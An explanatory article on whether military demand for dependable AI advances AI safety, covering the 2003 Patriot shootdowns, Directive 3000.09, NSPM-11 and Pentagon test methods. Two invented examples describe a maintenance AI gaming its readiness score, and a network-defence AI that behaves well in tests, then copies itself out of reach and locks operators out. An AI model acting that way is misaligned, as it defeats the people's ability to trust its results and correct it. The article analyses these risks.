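# Military demand for dependable AI and its effect on AI safety

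## What militaries want from AI, and the question it raises

Armed forces that buy artificial intelligence (AI) want it to do what their commanders intend and nothing else. They write this requirement into directives and contracts, and they pay engineers to test for it. Researchers in AI safety, a field that grew up mostly outside the military, have a wider concern. They worry that developers may build AI systems powerful enough to cause enormous harm without knowing how to give those systems the aims they intend. The two concerns share much of their vocabulary, but people disagree about whether money spent on the first helps at all with the second.

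Military demand for autonomous weapons is growing. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a command devoted to autonomous warfare at the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration rebranded the Department of War in 2025). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed the command two months earlier. US policy counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Such weapons predate the current wave of AI. The Israeli Harpy drone, for example, has been able to find and destroy enemy radars by itself since the early 1990s (Just Security, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, 2026). Another early example is the American Patriot, a highly automated missile system, and there is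 an unusually full record of what happened when it did something its owners did not want.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, the Army psychologist John Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier US system built to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, where the sky is crowded and a radar track is easier to misread, and the Army at first told its units not to use automatic mode. It began using the mode in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an interception. According to Hawley, the Army came out of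 the war trusting the automatic mode more than was justified.

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming directly at them on their screen. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, killing the Tornado's pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and its navigator, Flight Lieutenant Dave Williams, as The Independent reported in *'Friendly fire' protection failed in shot-down Tornado*.

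*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF Board of Inquiry's findings, lists several contributory factors. The Patriot computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a jet starting its descent met them. The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The Patriot battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had no wide picture of the airspace. The crew also had not loaded one of the IFF codes that all coalition aircraft used. They had about one minute to decide, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Board thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified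 the Tornado as its flight path changed.

US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. It found no negligence, and nobody faced discipline, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

Hawley recounts that commanders reacted at once by having the batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready status, because commanders wanted a second look before each engagement. On 2 April this precaution contributed to the death of Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot who was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. Radar interference had produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge at the battalion's command post ordered the launchers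 to ready status, meaning only to prepare, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. When the interceptor neared the place where the missile should have been, its seeker searched for a target and found White's jet.

Central Command's public account differs in places from Hawley's. According to its investigators, two batteries and the command post each mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, and each grew more confident because the others agreed. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that the command post then ordered the launch of two missiles. The investigators did not explain the original mistake. In the passage NBC News quoted in *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the command post ordered the battery "to launch status", which fits Hawley's version better than a plain order to fire.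 A Central Command spokeswoman said that no disciplinary action was warranted, but Hawley remembers an Army board recommending a reprimand for the officer who gave the order. He thought it undeserved because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, judged the Patriot a substantial success in Iraq at its main job, missile defence. Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they protected, and none did any damage. But the Army had set up the Patriot for heavy missile attacks, and in Iraq it met those nine missiles among some 41,000 coalition flights. With around 60 batteries operating, friendly aircraft must have passed through a Patriot's field of view millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to occur. By Hawley's count, two of the eleven engagements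 hit friendly aircraft.

Hawley had written a paper in 1992 on how people fail at supervising automated air defence. One of the Army's investigators later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

### Why a state wants predictable machines

The most obvious reason a military wants dependable AI is to protect its own people. Three airmen died in 2003 because Patriot missile systems and their crews misidentified friendly aircraft. Navies and air forces still make such errors. In December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, as The War Zone reported in *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. The investigators' summary describes a ship under attack by drones and missiles while its own jets were returning, much like the situation the Patriot crews faced.

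Command authority also depends on orders producing the action the commander intended, and the order to ready the launchers produced a different one. Such gaps matter more as machines do more by themselves. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to envisage systems in which AI initiates an action and a human monitors it, according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human remains in the loop for every critical operational decision. Hawley's experience suggests some caution about such assurances. Officials told him for years that the Patriot met the requirement of "positive human control", but in practice this could mean little more than a person sitting at the console.

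The law of war is another reason to want dependable AI, because it holds people responsible for attacks, and people can answer only for what they could foresee. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a commander sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks, but the formation scatters before the drones arrive. If the swarm then hunts for individual tanks and hits an unlawful target, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible. If the swarm behaved predictably when its target disappeared, the commander would at least know what he was approving.

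Another risk is unintended escalation. In a small example from Iraq, a Patriot battery wrongly tracked another American fighter, and the pilot responded by bombing the radar, as Fox News reported in *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. Between nuclear powers, the same pattern could be disastrous. Paul Scharre describes in *Army of None* how a Soviet satellite warning system falsely reported an American nuclear launch on the night of 26 September 1983. The Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks before and was on alert for retaliation.

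Finally, soldiers do not use tools they distrust, or their superiors stop them from doing so. UPI (2003) reported that White had counted the Army's Patriots among the things he most needed to avoid on his missions. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other* quotes the air-power analyst Benjamin Lambeth, who wrote that other allied aircrews grew noticeably more tense inside Patriot range. After White's death, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved the shot. Ballistic missiles often leave no time to ask for approval. Hawley concludes that the decision took the Patriot out of the fight, and that only luck kept this from mattering, since Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. For a defence ministry, this may be the most persuasive reason on the list, because an expensive weapon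 that proves undependable can end up barred from use.

### What "dependable" means

Trust in the Patriot went from too high to almost none within two weeks, and neither level was based on good evidence about how the system would behave over Iraq. Assurance was missing in both cases. Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system will behave as required in its intended use. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets US policy on AI in national security, makes assurance one of its four pillars. It does not define assurance, but it defines four properties that such AI should have. The Patriot case is a useful test of what each property covers.

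| Term | Meaning in NSPM-11 | The Patriot in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions | Good against the Iraqi ballistic missiles |
| Robustness | The ability to keep up performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions | Poor in a sky full of friendly aircraft |
| Steerability | The ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives | Engineers could rewrite the criteria by hand |
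| Controllability | The ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to correct it when needed | Weak: little time, and few points at which an operator could intervene |

A system can score well on one of these and badly on another. If the Army had tested the Patriot only against incoming missiles, it would have measured reliability but learnt almost nothing about robustness. In the Tornado case, the software matched a flight path to a list, as programmed. Writers for The Cove, a professional education site of the Australian Army, took from the case the lesson that "automatic systems will work within the parameters given to them".

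Steerability is the property that has changed most since 2003. Engineers could open the Patriot's list of criteria and tighten any they disliked. A modern AI model usually contains no such list. Its developers train a large neural network on examples and feedback until the outputs look right, and they have only limited ways to find out what rule the network has learnt. It may be the rule they wanted, or a different one that gave the same answers during training.

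### Misalignment, and the question

That possibility leads to a kind of failure that the Patriot could not have, called misalignment, in which a system pursues aims other than those its developers or operators intended. An "aim" here is only an outcome that the system's behaviour is directed towards, and does not imply feelings or consciousness.

Suppose an air force trains a model to schedule maintenance and rewards it for each aircraft that counts as ready to fly. The model learns that it can raise the number by postponing the inspections in which mechanics find faults. It does this competently, every day and at every base. Reported readiness improves while the fleet becomes more dangerous. The software has not malfunctioned, and a test based on the same score would show excellent results. Someone has to notice that the score no longer reflects how many aircraft are fit to fly. In this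 case a mechanic probably would, and the air force could then retrain or discard the model.

Misalignment is catastrophic when the resulting harm is vast and hard to reverse. Suppose a government puts a much more capable system in charge of defending its computer networks, and training has left that system with the aim of staying in operation, whatever the harm to the country. The system behaves perfectly in tests because its developers would change it if it behaved badly. Once it has control, it copies itself to computers that its operators cannot reach and locks them out of the networks on which electricity, hospitals and military communications depend. The operators can then no longer correct it. This example is invented, like the one before it, and researchers disagree widely about how likely such an outcome is. It is relevant here because the system would have looked dependable until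 it acted against its operators.

A military would have reason to pay for weapons that behave as intended even if it had never heard of misalignment. Does that spending also lower the risk that powerful AI pursues aims nobody intended?

One answer is that military demand for dependable AI helps AI safety, because states will pay out of self-interest for methods of making AI predictable, and other developers can use those methods on non-military systems. Another is that this demand is irrelevant to safety, because a weapon that follows orders under known conditions reveals little about the aims of a far more capable system that can detect when it is being tested. The most pessimistic answer is that it makes AI less safe, because armed forces will deploy a weapon they trust sooner and more widely, which intensifies competition between states and puts more force under machines' control.

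## The rules that demand dependable military AI

Whether military demand helps AI safety depends partly on what armed forces require, and the most detailed public requirements are American. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, sets the rules for weapons that find or attack targets with some autonomy. The Pentagon first issued it in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. One of its stated purposes is to minimise "the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 were unintended engagements.

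Under the directive, a weapon fails when it does not perform as intended or designed, whether the cause is a coding error, a confused operator, enemy jamming or an unforeseen situation on the battlefield. To minimise failure, developers must reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". This is different from making the risk as small as possible, which a weapon that never fired would achieve. How safe a weapon must be therefore depends on how important the mission is to the Pentagon.

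Officials have sometimes disagreed about the directive's purpose. Some Pentagon leaders saw the 2012 version as a bureaucratic barrier to building any autonomous weapons, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. The 2023 version grew from 15 pages to 24, and most of the experts who spoke to Breaking Defense welcomed the additions, which include a flowchart and a working group to help weapons programmes through the process. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters, including Breaking Defense (2023), that the revision was "not a major policy change". He added that the directive bans no particular weapon. It sets conditions, which are easiest to explain with a hypothetical weapon.

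### One weapon, from proposal to battlefield

Suppose the US Army wants a loitering munition, a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. An operator would send it to a valley where the enemy hides mobile rocket launchers. A neural network trained on pictures of launchers would search the camera feed, and the munition would dive at the first match without human approval.

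The Army first has to decide whether the munition is semi-autonomous or autonomous under the Department of Defense's directive. It would be semi-autonomous if the operator chose a particular launcher or group of launchers and the munition only had to reach it. But "any launcher of this model in the valley" describes a class of targets, and under the directive, choosing a class does not count as selecting a target. The munition selects the target itself, so it is an autonomous weapon system.

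That means two rounds of approval by senior officials, unless an exemption applies. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are autonomous ones that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. Weapons that defend a staffed base or a crewed ship from sudden or massed attack, or defend a deployed drone, are also exempt if they select only materiel as targets and an operator supervises them. The Army's munition does not qualify for this defensive exemption because it searches for the enemy.

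The defensive exemption would probably cover a new system much like the Patriot in its automatic mode. The exemption exists because a crew under missile attack cannot wait and may need the machine to fire first. Yet the Tornado's crew died in this kind of situation. An exempt weapon must still go through the directive's testing and ordinary procurement, but the most senior officials do not have to review it.

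#### Approval to develop

The first review comes before formal development, at about the point where a programme has a preliminary design and its managers want to build the real thing. Three people must approve the munition: the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the country's second most senior military officer. No finished weapon exists yet, so they examine the design and plans.

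They must verify that the design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define this phrase. It cannot mean that a person must approve every attack, because that would forbid the munition outright. With this munition, most of the judgment would go into the decision to launch. The officer responsible would need to know who else is in the valley, how long the munition will search, and how often it mistakes a lorry carrying pipes for a rocket launcher.

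The munition must also complete its attack within a time and an area that fit the commander's intentions, and if it cannot, it must break off or consult the operator before continuing. Its engineers might program it to stay within the borders of the valley and to crash itself on open ground after forty minutes. This rule would settle the case imagined in Just Security, in which the tank formation scatters before the drones arrive, only if the commander had stated his intentions precisely enough for an engineer to turn them into limits.

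These limits may be the most interesting part of the review for AI safety because they do not depend on the neural network being right. A clock and a navigation system can end the attack even if the network has learnt to recognise the wrong vehicles, although an enemy who feeds the munition false coordinates could defeat the limit on area.

The reviewers then check how the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and whether it protects the munition against tampering and cyberattack. The Army must have a testing plan whose rigour matches the harm that an unintended engagement could do. Lawyers must have completed a preliminary review. Because this weapon contains AI, there must also be plans to make it consistent with the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI.

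#### Testing

Once the munition is approved, the Army builds it and puts it through test and evaluation. Verification checks that it meets its specification, and validation checks that it serves its real purpose. A munition might meet its specification by recognising 95 per cent of the launchers in a set of test photographs, and still be useless against crews who drape nets over their launchers. The directive therefore requires trials in realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts.

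The directive's 2023 text contains no step-by-step test procedure, but it requires "rigorous" testing to confirm that the AI in a weapon is robust according to its design requirements. Testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon's algorithms on new data. For example, if the enemy began painting its launchers in a new pattern, the Army would need to correct the munition within days. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* is therefore only partly right in describing the directive as not covering the use of AI or specific protocols for testing it.

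Testing must also include analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", which is the closest the directive comes to addressing misalignment. The directive gives no method for finding such behaviour and no standard for when testers have searched enough. Elsewhere it uses the vocabulary of older engineering. It requires testers to describe how a weapon moves between its operating states, which for the munition might be transit, search, attack and abort. This description can't cover everything the neural network might do within the search state, because nobody can list all those behaviours.

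#### Approval to field

A second review takes place before the Army puts the munition into operational use. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering, and the other two reviewers stay. The Department of Defense accepted plans at the first review but now requires demonstrations. Tests must have shown how the munition performs in realistic conditions, and that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct any unintended behaviour that appears later. The Army must have a system for monitoring changes in the munition's surroundings, data and use, and the lawyers must have finished their review.

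The controls must also show trained operators which actions the weapon will take and which it leaves to them, and operators must have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. A similar rule might have helped the officer who readied the Patriot launchers in April 2003.

Approval covers the weapon that the officials examined, and a substantially different version needs both reviews again. If the Army retrains the network to find air-defence radars in a city, the new version clearly needs them, because the targets and surroundings have changed. The case is less clear if the Army retrains the network on better pictures of the same launchers. Retraining adjusts numbers throughout a neural network, so a seemingly modest update may change its behaviour in unintended ways. The directive requires more testing after such changes to make sure that safety features still work, but somebody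 in the Pentagon has to judge whether the difference is substantial enough to require new reviews.

#### The waiver, and what the directive leaves out

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials who conduct the senior reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. The waiver covers only those reviews, so the testing requirements remain in force. But the clause does not define urgency or say when a waiver expires, and a war is likely to create both an urgent need and a reason to cut testing short.

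The directive binds every part of the Pentagon, from the Army and Navy to the Joint Staff, but it covers only weapon systems and excludes cyberspace capabilities and unarmed vehicles. Neither of the two invented examples of misalignment described earlier would reach the reviewers, because one system schedules aircraft maintenance and the other defends computer networks. This seriously limits what the directive can do about catastrophic misalignment, because the AI systems that most worry safety researchers are general-purpose models, which mostly run on ordinary computers rather than in weapons.

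Software that suggests targets is a harder case. American forces used a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic to identify almost a thousand targets on the first day of the war with Iran, according to a Washington Post article summarised by RTVI, a Russian-language broadcaster. Under the directive, a weapon that proposes targets to an operator is semi-autonomous as long as the operator decides, so it needs no senior review. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that this distinction is out of date. It proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That change would bring some advanced AI models under the directive for the first time.

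### Principles for all military AI

Besides its rules for weapons, the Pentagon has five principles that apply to every kind of AI. The secretary of defense adopted them in February 2020, and the Department of Defense's directive repeats them in full. Personnel must stay responsible for the AI they build and use. The "equitable" principle requires them to take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. AI must be traceable, so that the relevant people understand how it works and can audit it. It must also be reliable and governable, the two principles most relevant to dependability.

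Under this scheme, a reliable system has "explicit, well-defined uses", and the Pentagon tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service. This suits the loitering munition, which has one use, much better than it suits a chatbot. An officer can ask the same chatbot to summarise a report and to propose targets, and its success at the first task is poor evidence that it will succeed at the second.

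A governable system must do what its designers intended, and people must be able to detect unintended consequences and disengage or deactivate the system if it misbehaves. For the munition, this could mean a radio link that lets the operator call off an attack, and a safe default in case the enemy jams the link. An off switch is a good safeguard as long as the system does not tend to interfere with it. The principle does not address a system that behaves well until it has made itself impossible to switch off.

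In 2021 the Pentagon added six tenets of "responsible AI", which deal mostly with management. They cover governance, combat users' trust in AI, product life cycles, checks on requirements, cooperation with partners, and the workforce. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), they stress oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz directed a review of the tenets for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. She told reporters that the tenets are in a memo that the Pentagon has signalled people should implement, but that "it's not a department instruction". Some of the projects her team examined did not follow the tenets closely.

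The motive behind these documents is largely practical. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that the Pentagon set up its responsible AI programme to adopt AI faster while staying within the law and its ethical principles. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology goes further in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), saying, "Responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI." If he is right, armed forces will pay for a good deal of testing even if they have no interest in ethics, but they will have little reason to pay for the parts of AI safety that don't affect how well a weapon works.

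America's allies have adopted very similar language. NATO published six principles of responsible use with its first AI strategy in October 2021, among them reliability and governability. The principles are political commitments by the member states, and no court or inspector enforces them. NATO kept them when it revised the strategy in July 2024 and added the aim of creating an alliance-wide network for testing and evaluating AI.

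Britain has gone further towards turning principles into instructions. Its Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. A joint service publication (JSP) is a rulebook for the ministry and the armed forces, and the first part of JSP 936 is a directive they must follow. The publication builds on five ethical principles from 2022 and makes named senior officers responsible for applying them.

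| Document | Whom it binds | What reliability requires | What governability requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon ethical principles (2020) | The Pentagon, as policy; Directive 3000.09 also makes them a condition for approving weapons that contain AI | A well-defined use, and testing within that use throughout the system's life | Means to detect unintended consequences and to deactivate a misbehaving system |
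| Pentagon responsible AI tenets (2021) | Nobody strictly, though the Pentagon expects its staff to apply them | Verification and real-time monitoring | Oversight across the whole Pentagon |
| NATO principles (2021, kept in 2024) | Member states, by political commitment | Much the same as the Pentagon principle, with NATO or national certification where it exists | Much the same as the Pentagon principle, with suitable interaction between people and machines |
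| Britain's JSP 936 (2024) | The Ministry of Defence and the armed forces; suppliers through their contracts | Performance within acceptable limits, with regular reviews as the system or its setting changes | No principle of this name, but the ministry must define how people control a system throughout its life |

None of these documents sets a numerical limit, such as a maximum rate of mistaken attacks. That is reasonable for principles that must cover both a payroll program and a missile, but it means that the people who write the requirements for each system decide how dependable it must be.

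### China and other states

China's government also calls for reliable and controllable military AI, at least in its diplomacy. In a December 2021 position paper, it urged countries to improve the technology's safety, reliability and controllability, and to ensure that people can suspend AI weapons at any time. In a working paper submitted to UN talks in 2022, it distinguished acceptable autonomous weapons from unacceptable ones. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but people can use it reliably and always stop it.

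China's list of the features of an unacceptable weapon includes the ability to learn from its surroundings until its capabilities exceed what people expected. This is closer to the concerns of AI safety researchers than anything in Directive 3000.09. But the list also includes killing indiscriminately and being impossible to stop. If a weapon must have all the listed features to be unacceptable, which appears to be the paper's meaning, then China has proposed banning only weapons that hardly any army would want.

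China has published no equivalent of the American directive, so outsiders cannot trace the reviews a Chinese munition would go through. Articles by Chinese defence specialists give a better idea of the practical worries. Sam Bresnick, who works at the same Georgetown centre as Daniels, read dozens of them for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). The articles describe obstacles including poor military data, weak testing, and doubts about whether commanders could trust AI systems in combat. These specialists do not set policy, but they were writing in Chinese for one another, so their concern is better evidence of a real motive than a statement addressed to the UN.

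China's recent diplomacy is harder to interpret. In November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that rely on AI, and not to let advanced systems decide on major operations alone. Sky News Arabia's *تفاهم أميركي صيني.. هل يمنع الآلة من اتخاذ قرار القتل؟* notes that he gave no details of a written agreement, no definition of a major operation and no way to check compliance. The month before, 163 states had voted in the UN General Assembly for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. The United States and Russia voted against, and China abstained. TV3.lt's *Rusija ir Ukraina jau išbando, o JT ieško būdų apriboti* reports that Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations described China's position as carefully maintained ambiguity.

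Japan is more explicit. On 27 November 2026, its defence ministry published five principles for its armed forces' use of AI, including safety, reliability and human authority over decisions. The ministry also said it does not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons outside human control, according to UA.News' *Japan publishes AI rules for Self-Defense Forces*. States with very different politics and alliances therefore include reliability and human control in their principles, as one would expect if they want these things for their own military reasons.

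### The 2026 memorandum and the overdue revision

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, the US memorandum whose definitions of reliability and the other properties appear above. It applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role, and it replaced a memorandum from the Biden administration. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. Adoption is indeed the first of the memorandum's four pillars, ahead of assurance, which is third. The memorandum also directs agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff "without delay".

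The assurance pillar nevertheless covers much more than Directive 3000.09. Agencies must ensure that all the AI they adopt, in weapons or not, is "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The hypothetical network-defence system would fall under this rule. The same pillar also limits what suppliers can do to a system once the government depends on it.

Alongside the four properties, the White House memorandum calls for rigorous testing to assure the "confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability, and interoperability" of AI systems. Only reliability appears on both lists, and most of the other items to be tested are standard goals of computer security. An agency could test carefully whether a model leaks secrets or goes offline and still learn very little about whether its operators could correct it.

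Another provision directs agencies to prioritise research on technologies that enable all four properties. This may be the most valuable sentence in the memorandum for AI safety, because steerability, as the memorandum defines it, is close to what alignment researchers are trying to achieve. A state that worked out how to steer a powerful model in this sense would have solved much of the technical problem of misalignment, whatever its motives. But the research is to serve "mission requirements", and the memorandum provides no funding, which would have to come from Congress.

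The memorandum also gave officials 90 days to draw up a plan for more computing power, including a test range for national security AI, and 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to produce a joint strategy for managing AI risks. By the same date, the defense secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence were to submit standard methods for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI. Two White House officials review the methods before they are published "where appropriate" and at suitable levels of classification. If the methods are good and the government makes them public, any AI company can use them on its own models, but secret methods would mostly benefit the American agencies that hold them.

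Directive 3000.09 had a tighter deadline. The defense secretary was to update it within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and review it every year after that because AI is changing so quickly. The new version must ensure that the Pentagon adopts AI systems deliberately and that they operate within the chain of command. Opinions differ on how much should change. CSIS wants a broader definition of an autonomous weapon, while Noah Tan argued in Just Security in July that the existing definitions need an update but no overhaul. Congress may also intervene, since a Senate committee has approved its own rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

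The deadline passed without a published revision. According to RTVI, the Washington Post reported at the end of September that the Pentagon was still rewriting the directive. Vincent's 2 December report on the timetable for the Autonomous Warfare Command does not mention a new version, but her subject was the command, so she could have left out an update. The 2023 text therefore appears to be the latest public one. The command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027, with an approved mission to build cheap unmanned weapons quickly and in large numbers. Many of those weapons could need the senior reviews, so the contents of the revision will matter a great deal.

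The Post's article also includes a hint of American intentions. On 4 September, the last day of closed UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, American and Russian diplomats removed a draft text's requirements that such weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, according to three people familiar with the discussions. They also removed a provision for humans to check targets chosen by AI before an attack. The draft was only advisory, and the State Department did not answer the newspaper's questions. Work on a UN document continues, and UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document* reports that Britain has joined a consensus to prepare one, possibly as a binding protocol.

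The Post pointed out that the deleted passages resemble parts of the 2023 directive, which might suggest that the Pentagon plans to weaken those parts as well. But a government can reject an international duty to field reliable weapons and still insist on reliability in its own, because unreliable weapons endanger the soldiers who work near them.

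## How military testing produces evidence

Directive 3000.09 requires rigorous testing but leaves the methods to manuals, guidebooks and the long-standing practices of the armed forces' test centres. The US Air Force set up its test centre in 1951, partly because too many of its aircraft were crashing. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), which the Air Force requested, describes the sequence of tests the service has used since then and concludes that this sequence fails when applied to AI.

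### From requirement to battlefield

Before anyone can test the loitering munition imagined earlier, which searches a valley for rocket launchers, someone must write down what it has to do. The requirement might be to find nine launchers in ten and to attack anything else no more than once in a thousand dives. The programme office records these thresholds, and the decisions that depend on them, in a test and evaluation master plan.

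In developmental testing, engineers check whether the parts, and then the whole weapon, meet the technical specification, such as whether a drone's camera works in the cold and whether the drone flies safely. The Department of Defense's guidebook for this stage, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), also recommends looking early for emergent behaviour and for "calibrated trust", meaning that operators trust the system about as much as it deserves. This is meant to avoid costly rework.

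In operational testing, ordinary soldiers use the munition in conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange, to find out whether a unit can do its job with the weapon. A munition that fails goes back to developmental testing. If it passes, the Army issues it to its first units and declares "initial operating capability" once one of them can use it effectively. "Full operational capability" may come several years later and traditionally marks the end of testing.

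The manufacturer wants to sell the munition, and the programme office, which writes the test plan, wants to deliver it on time. Each service therefore gives operational testing to a separate agency. Under the Department of Defense directive, the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation sets standards for testing autonomous weapons and approves the operational test plans of major programmes. The director reports to Congress as well as to the defense secretary, but everyone in this chain works for the Pentagon or sells to it. Hegseth cut the director's staff in 2025.

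The under secretary for research and engineering oversees developmental testing and the writing of "concrete, testable requirements for all non-AI elements" of autonomous weapons. For the AI itself, the directive calls only for testable requirements that put the ethical principles into practice. The difference reflects how hard it is to write requirements for AI. An engineer can specify how far a radio link must reach, but nobody can fully describe what a rocket launcher looks like from the air. The National Academies committee said that choosing which requirements to test against is a "fundamental and persistent challenge" for AI.

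### The Pentagon's manual for testing AI

The committee found in 2023 that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI, and that its projects had improvised. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) now gives all the services a common procedure for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It took effect on 9 December 2024, and the Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications* still listed it without amendment in July 2026.

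The manual mainly covers supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples that people have labelled, such as photographs marked "launcher" or "lorry". It does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, or to generative AI, which includes chatbots. The Pentagon plans to add these when it has mature procedures for testing them. Until then, the manual, like the directive, leaves out most of the AI that worries safety researchers.

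For the systems it covers, the manual sets strict rules for data. Developers train the munition's network on one set of images and tune it on a second. They share a third set with the testers so that both measure the network in the same way. The testers also keep a fourth set that the developers never see, because developers who knew its contents could raise the network's score without improving the weapon. This set must contain no images from the other three, and it must include both familiar conditions and conditions that were absent from training.

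The manual tells programme managers to secure the testers' access to training data, trained models and the settings used in training. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) explain that this access matters because researchers who test machine learning usually work alongside the people who built the model, and many of their methods are inadequate when a company builds the system and a government organisation tests it.

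The testers must also choose what to measure. The manual lists accuracy, precision and recall, and an example shows why testers need all three. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 images in the independent set contain a launcher. The network marks 60 images as containing one, 45 of them correctly.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: the share of all images that the network labels correctly | (45 + 935) / 1,000 | 98% |
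| Recall: the share of real launchers that it finds | 45 / 50 | 90% |
| Precision: the share of its "launchers" that really are launchers | 45 / 60 | 75% |

Even with the network's accuracy at 98 per cent, a quarter of the munition's attacks would hit something other than a target if it dived at everything the network marked. A network that never marked any image would be 95 per cent accurate.

Testing continues after the Army fields the munition. Besides the monitoring that the directive requires, the manual calls for timely detection of "data drift" (a change in the inputs from those the developers used) and support for returning the system to an earlier version. However, when the GAO surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, KJZZ reported.

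### How many trials are enough?

Suppose the munition has made a series of test dives without attacking anything but launchers. How low an error rate does that demonstrate?

Let p be the true chance of an error in each dive, and assume that the dives are independent of one another. The chance of n dives without an error is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers often work at 95 per cent confidence, which means finding the value of p at which a clean series would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

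(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n.

The testers can therefore claim an error rate below 1 per cent after 300 dives without an error. They need 3,000 such dives to claim a rate below 0.1 per cent, the figure in the imagined requirement. One error raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so they would then need about 4,700 dives to support the same claim.

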